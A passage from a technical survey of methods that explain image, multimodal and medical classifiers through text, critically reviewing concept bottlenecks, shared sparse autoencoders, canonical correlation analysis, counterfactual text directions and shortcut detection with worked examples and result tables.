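| Average | 36.5% | 34.3–36.5% | 48.5–51.1% |

The other methods perform at chance, so beating them is weak evidence of good retrieval. SHARCS is clearly above chance on shape and colour, modestly above it on size, and barely above it on material. It retrieves an object of the right colour less than a third of the time, which seems hard to reconcile with its judging 90% of captions correctly.

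A made-up model shows how both can be true. There are 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 96 kinds of object. The model sorts them into 12 arbitrary groups of eight, which need not correspond to anything a person could name, and accepts a caption whenever it falls into the same group as the picture. It accepts every true caption. It also accepts a false caption that names one of the other seven kinds in the group, which happens 7 times in 95 if the false captions are random. With equal numbers of true and false captions, its accuracy is about 96%. Retrieving a random object from the same group would match 44% of attributes on average, not far below the result for SHARCS.

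SHARCS does better than this on shape, so its space isn't completely arbitrary. But the example shows why solving the task is weak evidence that a model has learned human concepts. The loss rewards the model for keeping whatever separates true captions from false ones, and material is almost useless for that because only one false caption in 95 differs from the true one in material alone.

Nor is the closeness of matching pairs independent evidence, because the distance term in the loss produces it. (On caption match, the term applies only to pairs whose caption is true.)

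### Concepts that an image and a report must agree on

One way to make concepts more recognisable is to require that each can be identified from a text. Alukaev, Kiselev and colleagues (2023) train an image classifier this way in *Cross-Modal Conceptualization in Bottleneck Models*. The model learns the concepts during training, so each training image needs only an accompanying text, such as the radiologist's report on an X-ray, and no concept labels.

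They treat the concepts as hidden variables that are either on or off. One network predicts them from the image and another predicts them from the text, and each then predicts the label from its own list of concepts. A third term in the loss penalises disagreement between the two lists. Suppose the image network gives concept i the probability fᵢ of being on, and the text network gives it cᵢ. With mᵢ as the average of the two, the penalty is

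D = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ KL(fᵢ ‖ mᵢ) + KL(cᵢ ‖ mᵢ) ],

where N is the number of concepts and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the image network says 0.9 and the text network says 0.7, the concept contributes about 0.06 to the sum. If the text network says 0.1, it contributes 0.74. A visual pattern that has no trace in the text is therefore expensive to use as a concept.

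The text network also provides the concepts' names. For each concept, it learns how much attention to give each word, and the words with the most attention on average become the concept's description. Alukaev and colleagues make the concepts compete for words so that several concepts don't end up with the same one. A spare slot collects words that belong to no concept. After training, they discard the text network, and the image network classifies new images alone.

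The experiments used three datasets. Shapes has 2,700 drawings of a coloured shape with generated captions. CUB-200 has 11,788 photographs of birds, with captions generated from a list of attributes. The third dataset has 15,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, with free-text reports written by radiologists. For these, the model has to predict whether the image shows a pathology. The F1 score measures classification accuracy by combining precision and recall. The disentanglement score is 1 if each hidden variable tracks at most one human-labelled attribute.

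| | Shapes | Birds | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, ordinary network | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| F1, cross-modal bottleneck | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Disentanglement, ordinary network | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Disentanglement, cross-modal bottleneck | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

On Shapes, the text clearly helps, though it slightly reduces accuracy. One hidden variable separates squares from triangles, and its top words are "triangular" and "quadratic". On birds, the gain is small. On X-rays, where an explanation would matter most, the concepts have almost no one-to-one relation to the 14 labelled findings. The error score there is 1.00 for every model tested, which would normally mean that the concepts predict the findings no better than guessing each finding's average.

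The disentanglement score may be a poor guide to how well a model separates concepts. A standard concept bottleneck model, trained on the labelled attributes one by one, scores only 0.50 on Shapes, below the ordinary network. But a model with a separate unit for each attribute seems unlikely to have more tangled concepts than the ordinary network.

The method might also be expected to work less well on the X-rays because it looks for concepts that predict the label and that both the image and the report reveal, and the label itself fits that description. A variable meaning "something is wrong with this chest" would be easy to find in both modalities and extremely useful for the prediction, and the loss does little to make the model split it into pneumothorax, oedema and other specific findings. With nine or 200 classes, one such variable isn't enough, which may be part of why the method does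 better there.

Alukaev and colleagues also asked a practising radiologist to judge the concepts. Each of ten questions showed five X-rays that shared a concept, the words attached to that concept and one word from elsewhere, and the radiologist had to pick the word that didn't belong. The score is highest when the radiologist picks correctly, and otherwise depends on how weakly the model linked the chosen word to the concept. The method scored 0.72, against 0.66 for a bottleneck whose concepts came from a language model. With one radiologist and ten questions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

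The most convincing result is about shortcuts. Alukaev and colleagues printed the number of the correct class in the corner of every training image but left it off the test images, so a network that had learned to read the number would do badly. The cross-modal model beat the ordinary one by 0.04 on Shapes, 0.01 on birds and 0.02 on X-rays, even though it does slightly worse on all three under normal conditions. Its advantage here makes sense because the captions never mention the printed number. Random errors in the text seem to do little harm, since replacing a tenth of the Shapes captions with random ones lowered F1 only from 0.96 to 0.94. Alukaev and colleagues point out that text that consistently leaves out something important would be a more serious problem.

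In Huang and Chang's shape counter, it was easy to find a match for a concept but hard to know whether the model relied on it. In these bottlenecks, as in any concept bottleneck, the label depends on the hidden variables by construction, but it is uncertain whether a variable means what its words suggest. Restricting variables to on and off values limits how much extra information they can carry but doesn't fix their meaning, and Alukaev and colleagues warn that the explanations aren't guaranteed to be faithful.

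### One set of features for several finished models

Both methods train a new model, which doesn't help someone who wants to understand an existing one. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) instead trains a shared sparse autoencoder on the activations of existing models, without changing them. Its main experiment uses CLIP's image encoder, CLIP's text encoder and DINO, an image model trained without text. For each of the three, the autoencoder has a separate encoder that maps activations to the same 8,192 features and a separate decoder that maps the features back to activations.

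Dhimoïla and colleagues, with the method built on their Iso-Energy assumption, encourage an image and its caption to activate the same features. SPARC makes it compulsory. For each item, the method adds up the scores that the three streams give to each feature, picks the 64 features with the highest totals, and sets all the others to zero in every stream. The streams can still differ in how strongly they activate the chosen features. A second part of the loss asks each stream's features to reconstruct the other streams' activations as well as its own:

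L = Σₛ E(xˢ, Dₛ(zˢ)) + λ · Σₛ≠ₜ E(xᵗ, Dₜ(zˢ)).

Here zˢ is the list of features for stream s, Dₜ is the decoder for stream t, and E is the reconstruction error.

To measure alignment, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues take the 50 test images on which a feature is most active in one stream, count how often each human label appears among them, and do the same for another stream. The score is the overlap between the two sets of counts, from 0 for no labels in common to 1 for identical counts.

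| | With cross-reconstruction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Streams share their active features | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Each stream picks its own | 0.26 | 0.17 |

An earlier method, the Universal Sparse Autoencoder, scores 0.22 on the same test. The improvement is large, but most of it comes from the rule that all streams use the same features, which partly guarantees a high score. Suppose there are three features and only one can be active. An image gives them scores of 5, 4 and 0, and its caption gives them 0, 4 and 5. Separately, the image would activate the first feature and the caption the third. Added together, the scores are 5, 8 and 5, so both activate the second. That feature is then active on the same item in both modalities, and its most active items will tend to have the same labels, whether or not the two encoders had anything in common there.

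Cross-reconstruction is a fairer test because it checks whether the features carry useful information from one model to another. The decoder for DINO recovers 56% of the variance in DINO's activations from CLIP's image features and 41% from the caption features. When each stream selects its own features, the reconstructions of DINO's activations are worse than guessing the average. So a caption contains a good deal of what an image model represents, even one trained without language.

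The alignment makes single features worse at detecting categories in captions. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested how well the best single feature could detect each of 432 labelled categories, such as an object type. They measured this with a loss, where lower is better and guessing gives 0.693. The average loss on captions was 0.565 for the full method and 0.490 with neither the shared choice nor cross-reconstruction. The shared features also match individual images to captions less well than CLIP's original embeddings do. On a large collection called Open Images, the correct caption came first for 3.4% of images, compared with 9.8% for CLIP. Many Open Images captions are nearly interchangeable, which makes the task hard for any method but doesn't explain why SPARC does so much worse than CLIP.

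The shared features can be used to highlight the part of an image that matches a phrase, and this works even in DINO, nearly as well as in CLIP. But in a picture of a bedroom, the phrases "wall", "lamps" and "pillows" all highlight the bed, and in a picture of a dog on a lawn, "grass" mostly highlights the dog. As in the example of the cow and the grass, the features confuse a prominent object with its usual surroundings. CLIP's own embeddings handle these cases better, so the shared features lose some of the finer distinctions that the original model makes. Common categories have a different problem. More than 500 features have "person" as their most frequent label, and some of these are active on images without any people.

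### Canonical correlation analysis

One can also compute the shared directions with a formula instead of training an autoencoder. Canonical correlation analysis, which Harold Hotelling published in 1936, does this for two sets of measurements of the same items. For paired image embeddings x and text embeddings y, it finds a direction u in the image space and a direction v in the text space that make the projections x · u and y · v as strongly correlated as possible. It then does the same for a second pair of directions, whose projections must be uncorrelated with those of the first pair, and so on.

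The calculation has three steps. First, subtract each modality's average, which removes the distance between the centres of the image and text embeddings. Second, rescale each modality so that its spread is 1 in every direction, which is known as whitening. Third, compute the correlations between the whitened images and the whitened texts,

M = Σ_X^(−1/2) · Σ_XY · Σ_Y^(−1/2),

and find the directions in which M is largest with a singular value decomposition. Σ_X and Σ_Y are the covariance matrices of the images and the texts, and Σ_XY contains the covariances between them. The singular values of M are the correlations.

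A small example shows why the whitening matters. Suppose the image embedding has one coordinate for brightness, with a standard deviation of 10, and one for how much the picture looks like a dog, with a standard deviation of 1. The text embedding has one coordinate for length, with a standard deviation of 2, and one for the word "dog", with a standard deviation of 1. Brightness and length have a covariance of 2, the two dog coordinates have a covariance of 0.9, and all other covariances are zero. Ranked by covariance, brightness and length would be the strongest link. After whitening, their correlation is 2 / (10 × 2) = 0.1, while that of the dog coordinates is still 0.9, so canonical correlation analysis ranks the dog pair first.

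In *SCoCCA*, Gordon, Levi and Gilboa (2026) apply this to CLIP. They point out that, on whitened embeddings, the half of CLIP's training loss that pulls matching pairs together is proportional to what canonical correlation analysis maximises. This explains why the two methods are compatible, but it covers only half of the loss, so their statement that optimising one implicitly optimises the other is somewhat too strong.

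The directions come without names. Gordon and colleagues name them by taking ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, computing the average image embedding of each class, and finding the one-to-one assignment of directions to classes with the highest total similarity. Every direction gets a class, even where the fit is poor. The names therefore come from labelled images rather than from the text, whose part is limited to influencing which directions the method finds. To explain a new picture, the method writes its embedding x as a weighted sum of the concept vectors, with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero:

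minimise ½ ‖Cw − x‖² + λ · Σ |wᵢ|,

where the columns of C are the concept vectors and w holds the weights.

Gordon and colleagues then test how changing the concepts affects a simple classifier, which they trained to predict a picture's class, out of 500 ImageNet classes, from its CLIP embedding. To test a concept such as "beagle", they set its weight to zero for a beagle picture, rebuild the picture's embedding, and measure how much the classifier's probability for "beagle" falls. They also move the weight from one concept to another and measure how much the probability of the new class rises.

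| | SCoCCA | SpLiCE | TCAV | Varimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses text | yes | yes | no | no |
| Fall after removing a concept | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Rise after inserting a concept | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Zero-shot accuracy after rebuilding | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Share of energy in the ten strongest concepts | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

SpLiCE describes an image as a sum of CLIP's text embeddings, TCAV finds concept vectors with a classifier, and Varimax rotates the main directions of variation among the images. TCAV, which uses no text, is slightly better than SCoCCA at removing a concept. SCoCCA is well ahead at inserting one, and it loses almost none of CLIP's accuracy, which is 0.75 on the same task.

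These interventions test reliance directly, but the concepts tested are the classes themselves. Showing that a classifier relies on the "beagle" direction to predict "beagle" is some evidence that the method works, but it explains little about the prediction. A better explanation would refer to something like drooping ears, and the experiment doesn't test concepts of that kind.

The explanations are also long. Accuracy is best when about half of the 500 weights are zero, which leaves around 250 concepts for a single picture. SpLiCE gives much shorter descriptions, with 89% of the energy in ten concepts, but they capture the embedding so poorly that accuracy drops to 0.48.

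### Comparing images and text through named concepts

Another option is to name the concepts in advance and train a model to score both modalities on them. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds two layers to a frozen CLIP model. One converts an image embedding into a score for each concept on a list, and the other does the same for a text embedding. The list comes from asking a language model for the typical features and surroundings of each class.

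The main change is in how the model reaches a decision. An ordinary concept bottleneck ends in a trained classifier, and with enough concepts such a classifier can do well even when the concept scores are random mixtures of the original features (a form of information leakage). Shi and colleagues remove the classifier. The model converts the name of each class into concept scores and compares them with the image's scores. If I and T are the two lists, with negative scores set to zero, the result is

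z = e^τ · (sum of the n largest products Iᵢ · Tᵢ) / (‖I‖ · ‖T‖),

where τ is a learned constant. Suppose there are three concepts, "whiskers", "wheels" and "fur". A picture has the scores (0.8, 0, 0.6), the word "cat" has (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the word "car" has (0, 1, 0). Leaving out the constant, "cat" gets 0.48 from whiskers and 0.48 from fur, for a total of 0.96, and "car" gets 0. The explanation is simply the list of products, and it adds up exactly to the score. Because any text can take the place of the class name, the same model can also search for images.

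Training needs labels for both layers, and Shi and colleagues generate them automatically. They use the object detector OWLv2 to mark which concepts are visible in each image, and a language model's embeddings to measure how closely each concept is related to each text. The loss penalizes both disagreement with these labels and errors on the task. Unlike in SHARCS, the concept each coordinate should represent is fixed from the start, so the coordinate represents it about as accurately as the detector identifies it.

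When each decision can use only its five strongest concepts, the model averages 71.08% on four standard image collections, 2.48 points above the best earlier bottleneck, VLG-CBM (68.60%). Almost all of that gain comes from ImageNet, and on birds the new model is slightly worse. The 23.28-point improvement reported in the abstract matches the model's lead over the mean of four earlier methods, one of which averages only 18.94%.

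How much accuracy the layers lose relative to CLIP depends on how well the list of concepts fits the task. When Shi and colleagues trained the layers on each collection with a list made for it, accuracy averaged 3.94 points below that of a classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings. They also trained one version on general web images with a fixed list of 15,000 concepts and tested it on collections that were not in its training data. The average loss was 9.84 points, and on birds accuracy fell from 62.3% to 36.3%. A general vocabulary probably lacks the details of plumage that separate similar species. This version also drops the limit of five concepts, so its full explanations can be much longer.

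Some of the explanations show that a coordinate's name can still fail to match what it represents. For the query "crane, the animal", the model retrieves a picture of a bird, and the explanation lists "cranes" and "wild animals" as the main reasons, with "lobster" third. In another case, the model labels a picture "barbershop" partly because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", though the picture has no such sign. Setting that concept's score to zero corrects the label. These explanations are faithful in the sense that the model did rely on those coordinates, whatever they represent, but the names are misleading.

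Shi and colleagues also tested on a large scale whether changing concepts changes predictions in the expected way. For every test image in ImageNet, they raised the scores of the concepts labelled as present. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06% on ImageNet, and from 76.46% to 83.16% on birds. As a control, they shuffled the labels, so that they raised the same number of scores but for the wrong concepts. Accuracy then fell to 81.08% on ImageNet and 53.54% on birds. This rules out the possibility that raising any set of scores would help.

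The gain in accuracy may have come from how the images were labelled, and the control with shuffled labels doesn't rule this out. When Shi and colleagues labelled the training images, they gave the detector only the concepts listed for each image's correct class. If they labelled the test images in the same way, a picture of a beagle could receive concepts from the list for beagles but none that appear only on the list for cats. Raising the labelled scores would then push the prediction towards the right answer regardless of what the detector found in the picture. Shuffling the labels removes both this hint and the labels' meaning, so the control can't show which of them improved accuracy. One could check by giving the detector the full list of concepts for every test image, or by raising the scores of concepts that are on the correct class's list but not visible in the picture. If accuracy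 rose just as much with the invisible concepts, the gain would have come from the class list.

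## Explaining finished image and sound classifiers in words

Most image classifiers learn only from pictures and class labels, so they have no layer of named concepts like the one Shi and colleagues added to CLIP. To explain such a classifier in words, researchers leave the trained model unchanged and connect its activations to language, usually through CLIP, which has a text encoder.

### A linear map into CLIP's space

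In 2023, Moayeri and colleagues showed that a very simple map can make this connection. Let f(x) be the activations that a classifier computes for a picture x just before its last layer, and let E(x) be CLIP's embedding of the same picture. They ran ImageNet's training pictures through both models and found the matrix W and the shift b that minimise

(1/n) · Σ ‖W f(x) + b − E(x)‖²,

where n is the number of pictures. This is ordinary linear regression, and it needs neither labels nor text. The result, W f(x) + b, lies in CLIP's space. Its cosine similarity with the embedding of a phrase such as "in a tree" measures how well the phrase fits the picture, as the classifier represents it.

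Class names can also serve as phrases, which makes it possible to test the map. Vision transformers trained without labels sorted pictures into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy. Most models did little better than chance at recognising digits, perhaps because training on ImageNet doesn't require telling digits apart. But CLIP also recognises digits poorly, so the failure could come from either the models or CLIP.

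Moayeri and colleagues built a bottleneck classifier from 28 such phrases. It got 93.8% of the labels right, although its concept scores were only fair, with an AUROC of 0.8. A linear classifier given the true concept labels gets 94.5%. If the scores were just noisy copies of those labels, one would expect a larger gap. The likely reason is leakage, since a continuous similarity score can carry more information about the class than a yes-or-no label.

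Moayeri and colleagues also translated in the opposite direction. The last layer of a classifier computes the score of each class by multiplying f(x) with a list of weights for that class. They mapped each list of weights into CLIP's space and used a language model, GPT-2, to turn it into a single word. Crowd workers looked at pictures of the class and judged whether the word was relevant. They accepted 95.1% of the words for a ResNet-50, 94.5% for a Swin transformer and 92.2% for a transformer trained with the DINO method.

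Starting from the weights is a good idea because the classifier uses them to decide. But the workers were asked a lenient question. The word "dog" is relevant to all of ImageNet's many dog breeds, so it doesn't explain how the classifier tells a beagle from a foxhound.

### What is visible and what was decisive

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) raises the main objection to explaining single pictures this way. For a photograph that a classifier labels "cat", the aligner's answer is "cushions". The cushions take up much of the picture, but few people would accept them as the reason for the label.

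For example, suppose a classifier's f(x) has only two numbers, one for whiskers and one for cushions, and the aligner leaves them unchanged. The photograph has the values (1, 3). Its similarity to "whiskers" is 1/√10 = 0.32 and its similarity to "cushions" is 3/√10 = 0.95, so "cushions" is the closer match. But if the classifier's score for "cat" is twice the whisker value, the cushions contributed nothing to it.

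The aligner doesn't use the last layer. If one replaced that layer with another that detects sofas instead of cats, the best phrase for the photograph would still be "cushions". Yamauchi and colleagues similarly retrained only the last layers of several classifiers to detect more than one object per picture. For the prediction "person" in one photograph, the aligner's phrases were "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel".

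"Cushions" could still be right, since cats spend a lot of time on soft furniture and a classifier could have learned to use it as a clue. But the method would give the same answer even if the classifier had not learned this.

### From activations to a synthetic picture to words

TEXTER, the method that Yamauchi and colleagues propose instead, begins by finding the activations that contributed most to the prediction. It uses integrated gradients, a standard way of dividing a score among the numbers that produced it. If z is the list of activations and F(z) the score of the predicted class, activation j receives

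sⱼ = zⱼ · (average of ∂F/∂zⱼ as the activations grow from zero to z).

When F is a weighted sum Σ aⱼzⱼ, the gradient is always aⱼ, and the formula gives aⱼzⱼ. In the made-up example, whiskers would receive 2 and cushions 0. TEXTER keeps the six activations with the highest values.

Next, an optimiser creates a synthetic picture that excites these six as strongly as possible. It holds the strength of each spatial frequency fixed, so the picture stays closer to a natural photograph. Yamauchi and colleagues call the result a concept image, and in the cat example it emphasises whisker spots.

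TEXTER then passes the concept image through the classifier and a linear aligner like the one Moayeri and colleagues used, and retrieves the phrases closest to the result. The candidates are 100 phrases that GPT-3.5 wrote for the predicted class and 30 that a vision–language model generated from the photograph. Because these are already plausible reasons for the class, even a poor choice can sound convincing.

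In transformers, single activations tend to mix several things. Yamauchi and colleagues therefore add a sparse autoencoder and apply the first two steps to its features. To check whether a concept image preserves the evidence for a prediction, they measured how often the classifier gave the concept image and the original photograph the same label, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

| Classifier | Same label, no autoencoder | Same label, with autoencoder |
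|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Vision transformer | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| DINO vision transformer | 0.08 | 0.89 |

The autoencoder makes the method usable on transformers. It makes the results somewhat worse on the other three models, which are convolutional networks. One drop, from 0.79 to 0.48, is too large to count among the "small decreases" that the paper describes.

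A concept image must pass this test to be a good guide to the prediction, but passing doesn't show that it is one. A classifier would label many pictures "cat", and they may not contain the same evidence as the photograph. On the ordinary vision transformer, the concept image gets the same label as the photograph 99% of the time, but the cosine similarity between their class scores is only 0.44.

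### Does TEXTER find better words?

Yamauchi and colleagues first compared methods by how closely the chosen phrases match TEXTER's concept images. TEXTER scores higher, as expected, because it selects phrases for their closeness to those images. The older method scores higher on all five classifiers when the phrases are compared with the original photographs instead. Neither comparison shows which words describe the reason for a prediction.

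A more informative test uses a segmentation model to find the part of the photograph each phrase refers to. The researchers gradually insert those parts into a blank picture and record how much the score of the predicted class rises. They ran the test on 100 photographs and included phrases drawn at random from the same list.

| Classifier | Random phrases | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
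| ResNet-18 | 0.469 | 0.476 | 0.508 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.490 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.508 | 0.498 | 0.549 |
| Vision transformer | 0.384 | 0.390 | 0.405 |
| DINO vision transformer | 0.432 | 0.447 | 0.470 |

TEXTER is best throughout, and also when the regions are deleted from the photograph instead, but the gains are small. More strikingly, the phrases from Moayeri and colleagues' method do about as well as random ones, which supports the objection about cushions.

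The test provides little information about the words themselves. "Cat body" and "striped pattern" pick out nearly the same pixels, so it would score them almost equally even if the classifier used only one of them. Any phrase that refers to a large part of the cat will score well, since uncovering the cat helps the classifier recognise it. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that their other metrics don't measure whether an explanation is causally faithful.

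Five months later, the same three researchers criticised TEXTER in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) because it still chooses words by their similarity in CLIP's space. For a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, TEXTER's explanation was about the seeds on the ground.

Their new method, FaithTrace, measures how the classifier responds to each phrase t. It finds the direction v in which a small change to f(x) would most increase the similarity between W f(x) + b and the phrase. It then computes how fast the class score F rises along that direction:

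influence = ∇F(f(x)) · v / ‖v‖.

For the brambling, the top phrase is "orange mottled plumage". By this measure, 62.5% of TEXTER's top phrases for the DINO vision transformer have a negative influence, meaning that strengthening them would make the predicted class less likely. On the other four classifiers, TEXTER's share is between 25% and 31%, lower than Text-To-Concept's. FaithTrace's share never exceeds 4.2%, as expected, because it chooses phrases by the same quantity that the comparison uses to score them.

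The influence score also measures how the prediction would change if a concept were added, which is slightly different from explaining the prediction itself. If F is a weighted sum with weights a, its gradient is a for every picture, and the influence is a · v / ‖v‖. A phrase can therefore score highly even when the photograph doesn't show what it describes. A cat facing away from the camera has no visible whiskers, yet "whiskers" could still come first, because adding whiskers would raise F. Integrated gradients, by contrast, give no credit to an activation of zero.

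### Pushing a picture along a text direction

Counterfactual methods ask what would have to change for the classifier to give another answer. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, introduced one called CounTEX, in which the changes are words. They obtain a direction for "striped" by subtracting two text embeddings and scaling the result to length one:

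v = T("a photo of striped object") − T("a photo of object").

The subtraction removes whatever the two texts have in common, including most of the offset between text and images. Unlike ordinary concept vectors, the direction doesn't depend on the choice of example pictures. Kim and colleagues found that two random samples of 30 pictures could give noticeably different vectors for the same concept, and very different explanations.

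To explain a prediction, CounTEX maps the picture's activations into CLIP's space with a small network A, adds a weighted sum of concept directions, maps the result back with a second network B, and runs the remaining layers of the classifier:

new prediction = top( B( A(f(x)) + Σ wᵢvᵢ ) ).

An optimiser adjusts the weights wᵢ until the prediction becomes a chosen target class. Penalties keep the total change small and most of the weights close to zero. The final weights are the explanation. To change the prediction for one image from polar bear to grizzly, the method adds "brown", "campsite" and "monastery" and takes away "white", "snow" and "iceberg".

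This tests reliance more directly than comparing a picture with phrases does, because the classifier's own last layers produce the new prediction. If a classifier doesn't use cushions, removing them won't change its prediction, however much of the picture they fill. The penalties then push the weight for cushions towards zero.

The weights aren't unique. The general list has 1,197 concepts, but the version of CLIP that Kim and colleagues used has only 512 dimensions, so many different combinations of weights produce exactly the same shift. The penalties determine which combination becomes the explanation. An odd word like "monastery" may therefore appear even though more sensible words could have produced the same shift.

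The best evidence for CounTEX comes from a single photograph of a hippopotamus that a classifier had mislabelled as a rhinoceros. CounTEX's explanation was that adding "water" and removing "field" would correct the label. When Kim and colleagues used an image editor to replace the background with water while preserving the animal, the classifier gave the right answer. They also found that most of the training pictures of rhinoceroses showed fields. This test changes the picture itself, so it doesn't depend on CLIP's directions or on the two maps.

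Their larger comparison is less convincing. They used two datasets that list the attributes of each class, such as stripes for zebras, to check whether the weights identify the attributes in which the original and the target class differ. On six combinations of classifier and dataset, CounTEX has an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for an earlier method that learns its directions from pictures. But the attributes describe the animals rather than what the classifier relies on. The explanation "field" for the rhinoceros error was correct about the classifier, but it would have counted as irrelevant or wrong if checked against a list of anatomical differences.

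### The way back into the classifier

The second map, B, is the weak point of this approach. Moayeri and colleagues had already found that mapping from CLIP to a classifier worked less well than the reverse, possibly because CLIP's space has fewer dimensions. Kim and colleagues measured B's error relative to the size of the activations it should reproduce, and found an error of 0.33 for a ResNet-18 and 0.23 for a ResNet-50. Two different pictures of the same class differ by 0.71 and 0.77 on this scale, so B preserves a good deal of information about the individual picture, but the classifier may rely on some of what B loses.

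A second problem is that B was trained on real pictures, but the optimiser gives it points that no picture produced, where its output may be unreliable. The optimiser searches for whatever changes the prediction, so it may exploit a small mistake in B if that changes the prediction more easily than a real change of concept would.

The map can also confuse concepts that occur together. In the invented collection of 100 pictures, a cow is present in 48 of the 50 with grass and in 2 of the 50 without. If, as an extreme case, CLIP recorded grass but not cows, B could at best predict cows from grass. Adding "grass" would then raise B's estimate of the cow activation from 0.04 to 0.96. The classifier would output "cow", and the explanation would attribute this to "grass" even if the classifier didn't use grass at all. Real embeddings record both, so the effect should be smaller, but a low average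 error doesn't rule it out.

Kim and colleagues trained the two maps to undo each other, which reduces the error for unchanged pictures but doesn't guarantee that a changed embedding will be mapped back with only the intended change.

Building the classifier directly on the joint embedding avoids the problem, because it needs neither map. Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, do this for a classifier that decides whether a photograph is private. A vision–language model describes the photograph, and their method subtracts the direction of each item in the description, alone or in combinations of up to three, to see whether the answer changes to "public". For a picture of a driving licence, removing "license" or "issuing agency" can change the answer. They found that CounTEX gave repetitive explanations on such photographs, often with concepts that weren't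 in the picture. Subtracting a word can also weaken related concepts. In one of their examples, removing "baby" also reduces the similarity to "one year old".

### Chest X-rays

In *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024), Sadashivaiah, Yan and Hendler adapted CounTEX to radiology and called the result CoCoX. They replaced CLIP with CheXzero, a similar model for chest X-rays and text, and used 192 concepts, mostly findings that radiologists had recorded in an existing dataset. The method starts from an X-ray with no finding and looks for the concepts that would make a classifier report an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) or a partly collapsed lung (atelectasis).

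As a first check, they added the name of each disease to the list of concepts. That name ranked first in 98% to 100% of cases, which shows that the optimiser finds an obvious answer when there is one. But they ran this check on a classifier built directly on CheXzero, so it doesn't test the map back.

They then compared the concepts with the signs radiologists say they look for. The table gives the share of the radiologists' primary signs that appear among the method's ten highest-ranked concepts, averaged over 1,000 images.

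| Disease | DenseNet121 | ResNet34 | Built on CheXzero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (1 sign) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pleural effusion (2 signs) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Atelectasis (2 signs) | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The classifier that needs no maps does at least as well as the others on every disease, which is consistent with the suspicion that the maps lose information. The perfect result for cardiomegaly is less impressive than it looks, because the leading concepts for that disease include "increased cardiac diameter", which is close to a definition of it.

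Sadashivaiah and colleagues describe these results as evidence that the explanations are faithful to the diseases, which is different from being faithful to the classifier. If a classifier had learned to recognise sick patients by their pacemakers, an explanation faithful to the classifier would mention pacemakers and do badly in this comparison.

### Ranking thousands of words to find shortcuts

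In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) look for clues of this kind, which work on the training data but have little to do with the disease. They study models that take pictures and text as input and answer in words. The main task is to complete a sentence about a photographed skin lesion with "benign" or "malignant".

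Their method starts from a set of unlabelled pictures and a long list of words, including the 20,000 most common in English. A CLIP-style model scores every picture against every word. For each word, a regression then finds the direction v in the multimodal model's own activations that best predicts those scores. If S is the log-probability of the answer "malignant" and aᵢ the activations for picture i, the importance of the word is

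ψ = (1/n) · Σ ∇S(aᵢ) · v,

the average rate at which the answer becomes more likely as the activations move along v. The researchers repeat the calculation on resampled sets of pictures and keep only words whose effect is statistically significant after correcting for the number of words.

Since v already lies in the model's activations, it doesn't have to be mapped back. CLIP only labels the pictures. Its labels can still be wrong, and v can still capture something that merely appears alongside what the word describes.

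To test the ranking, Janizek and colleagues trained versions of OpenFlamingo, an open multimodal model from 2023, on simple drawings. They controlled how strongly features such as colour or shape predicted the label, and measured how much changing each feature changed the model's answer. Across eight pairs of features, the correlation between the method's scores and these measured effects was 0.53. It was above 0.6 for six pairs, but the method failed on the two pairs that concern position (left or right, and top or bottom).

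The names were less reliable than the correlations suggest. The researchers used "loops" and "spots" for hollow and filled shapes because the words they had expected were not significant.

Janizek and colleagues ran a harder test that addresses the problem of cows and grass. They trained 60 models on drawings in which one feature counted against a label, then analysed them with drawings in which the same feature usually accompanied that label. A method that only correlates words with the model's answers got the direction of the feature's effect right in 18% of cases, worse than guessing, because the new drawings were deliberately misleading. Visual concept ranking, which also uses the model's gradients, got it right in 92%. This is good evidence, at least for simple drawings, that using gradients helps to separate what a model relies on from what happens to occur in the pictures used to analyse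 it.

On the skin photographs, "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) were among the words that made "malignant" more likely. The pictures that scored highest on these words showed blue or purple ink, with no tattoos or bleeds. Dermatologists use this ink to mark a lesion before a biopsy. The ink is a shortcut for the classifier because a marked lesion is one that a doctor already finds suspicious.

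The effect depended on the prompt. Adding solved examples to the prompt made one version of OpenFlamingo more accurate for patients with darker skin and less accurate for patients with lighter skin. Some of the same researchers had already seen this pattern in GPT-4o. According to the ranking, ink should affect the model's answers for darker skin with or without the examples, but for lighter skin only without them. When Janizek and colleagues drew ink dots on generated pictures of skin, the answers changed as expected.

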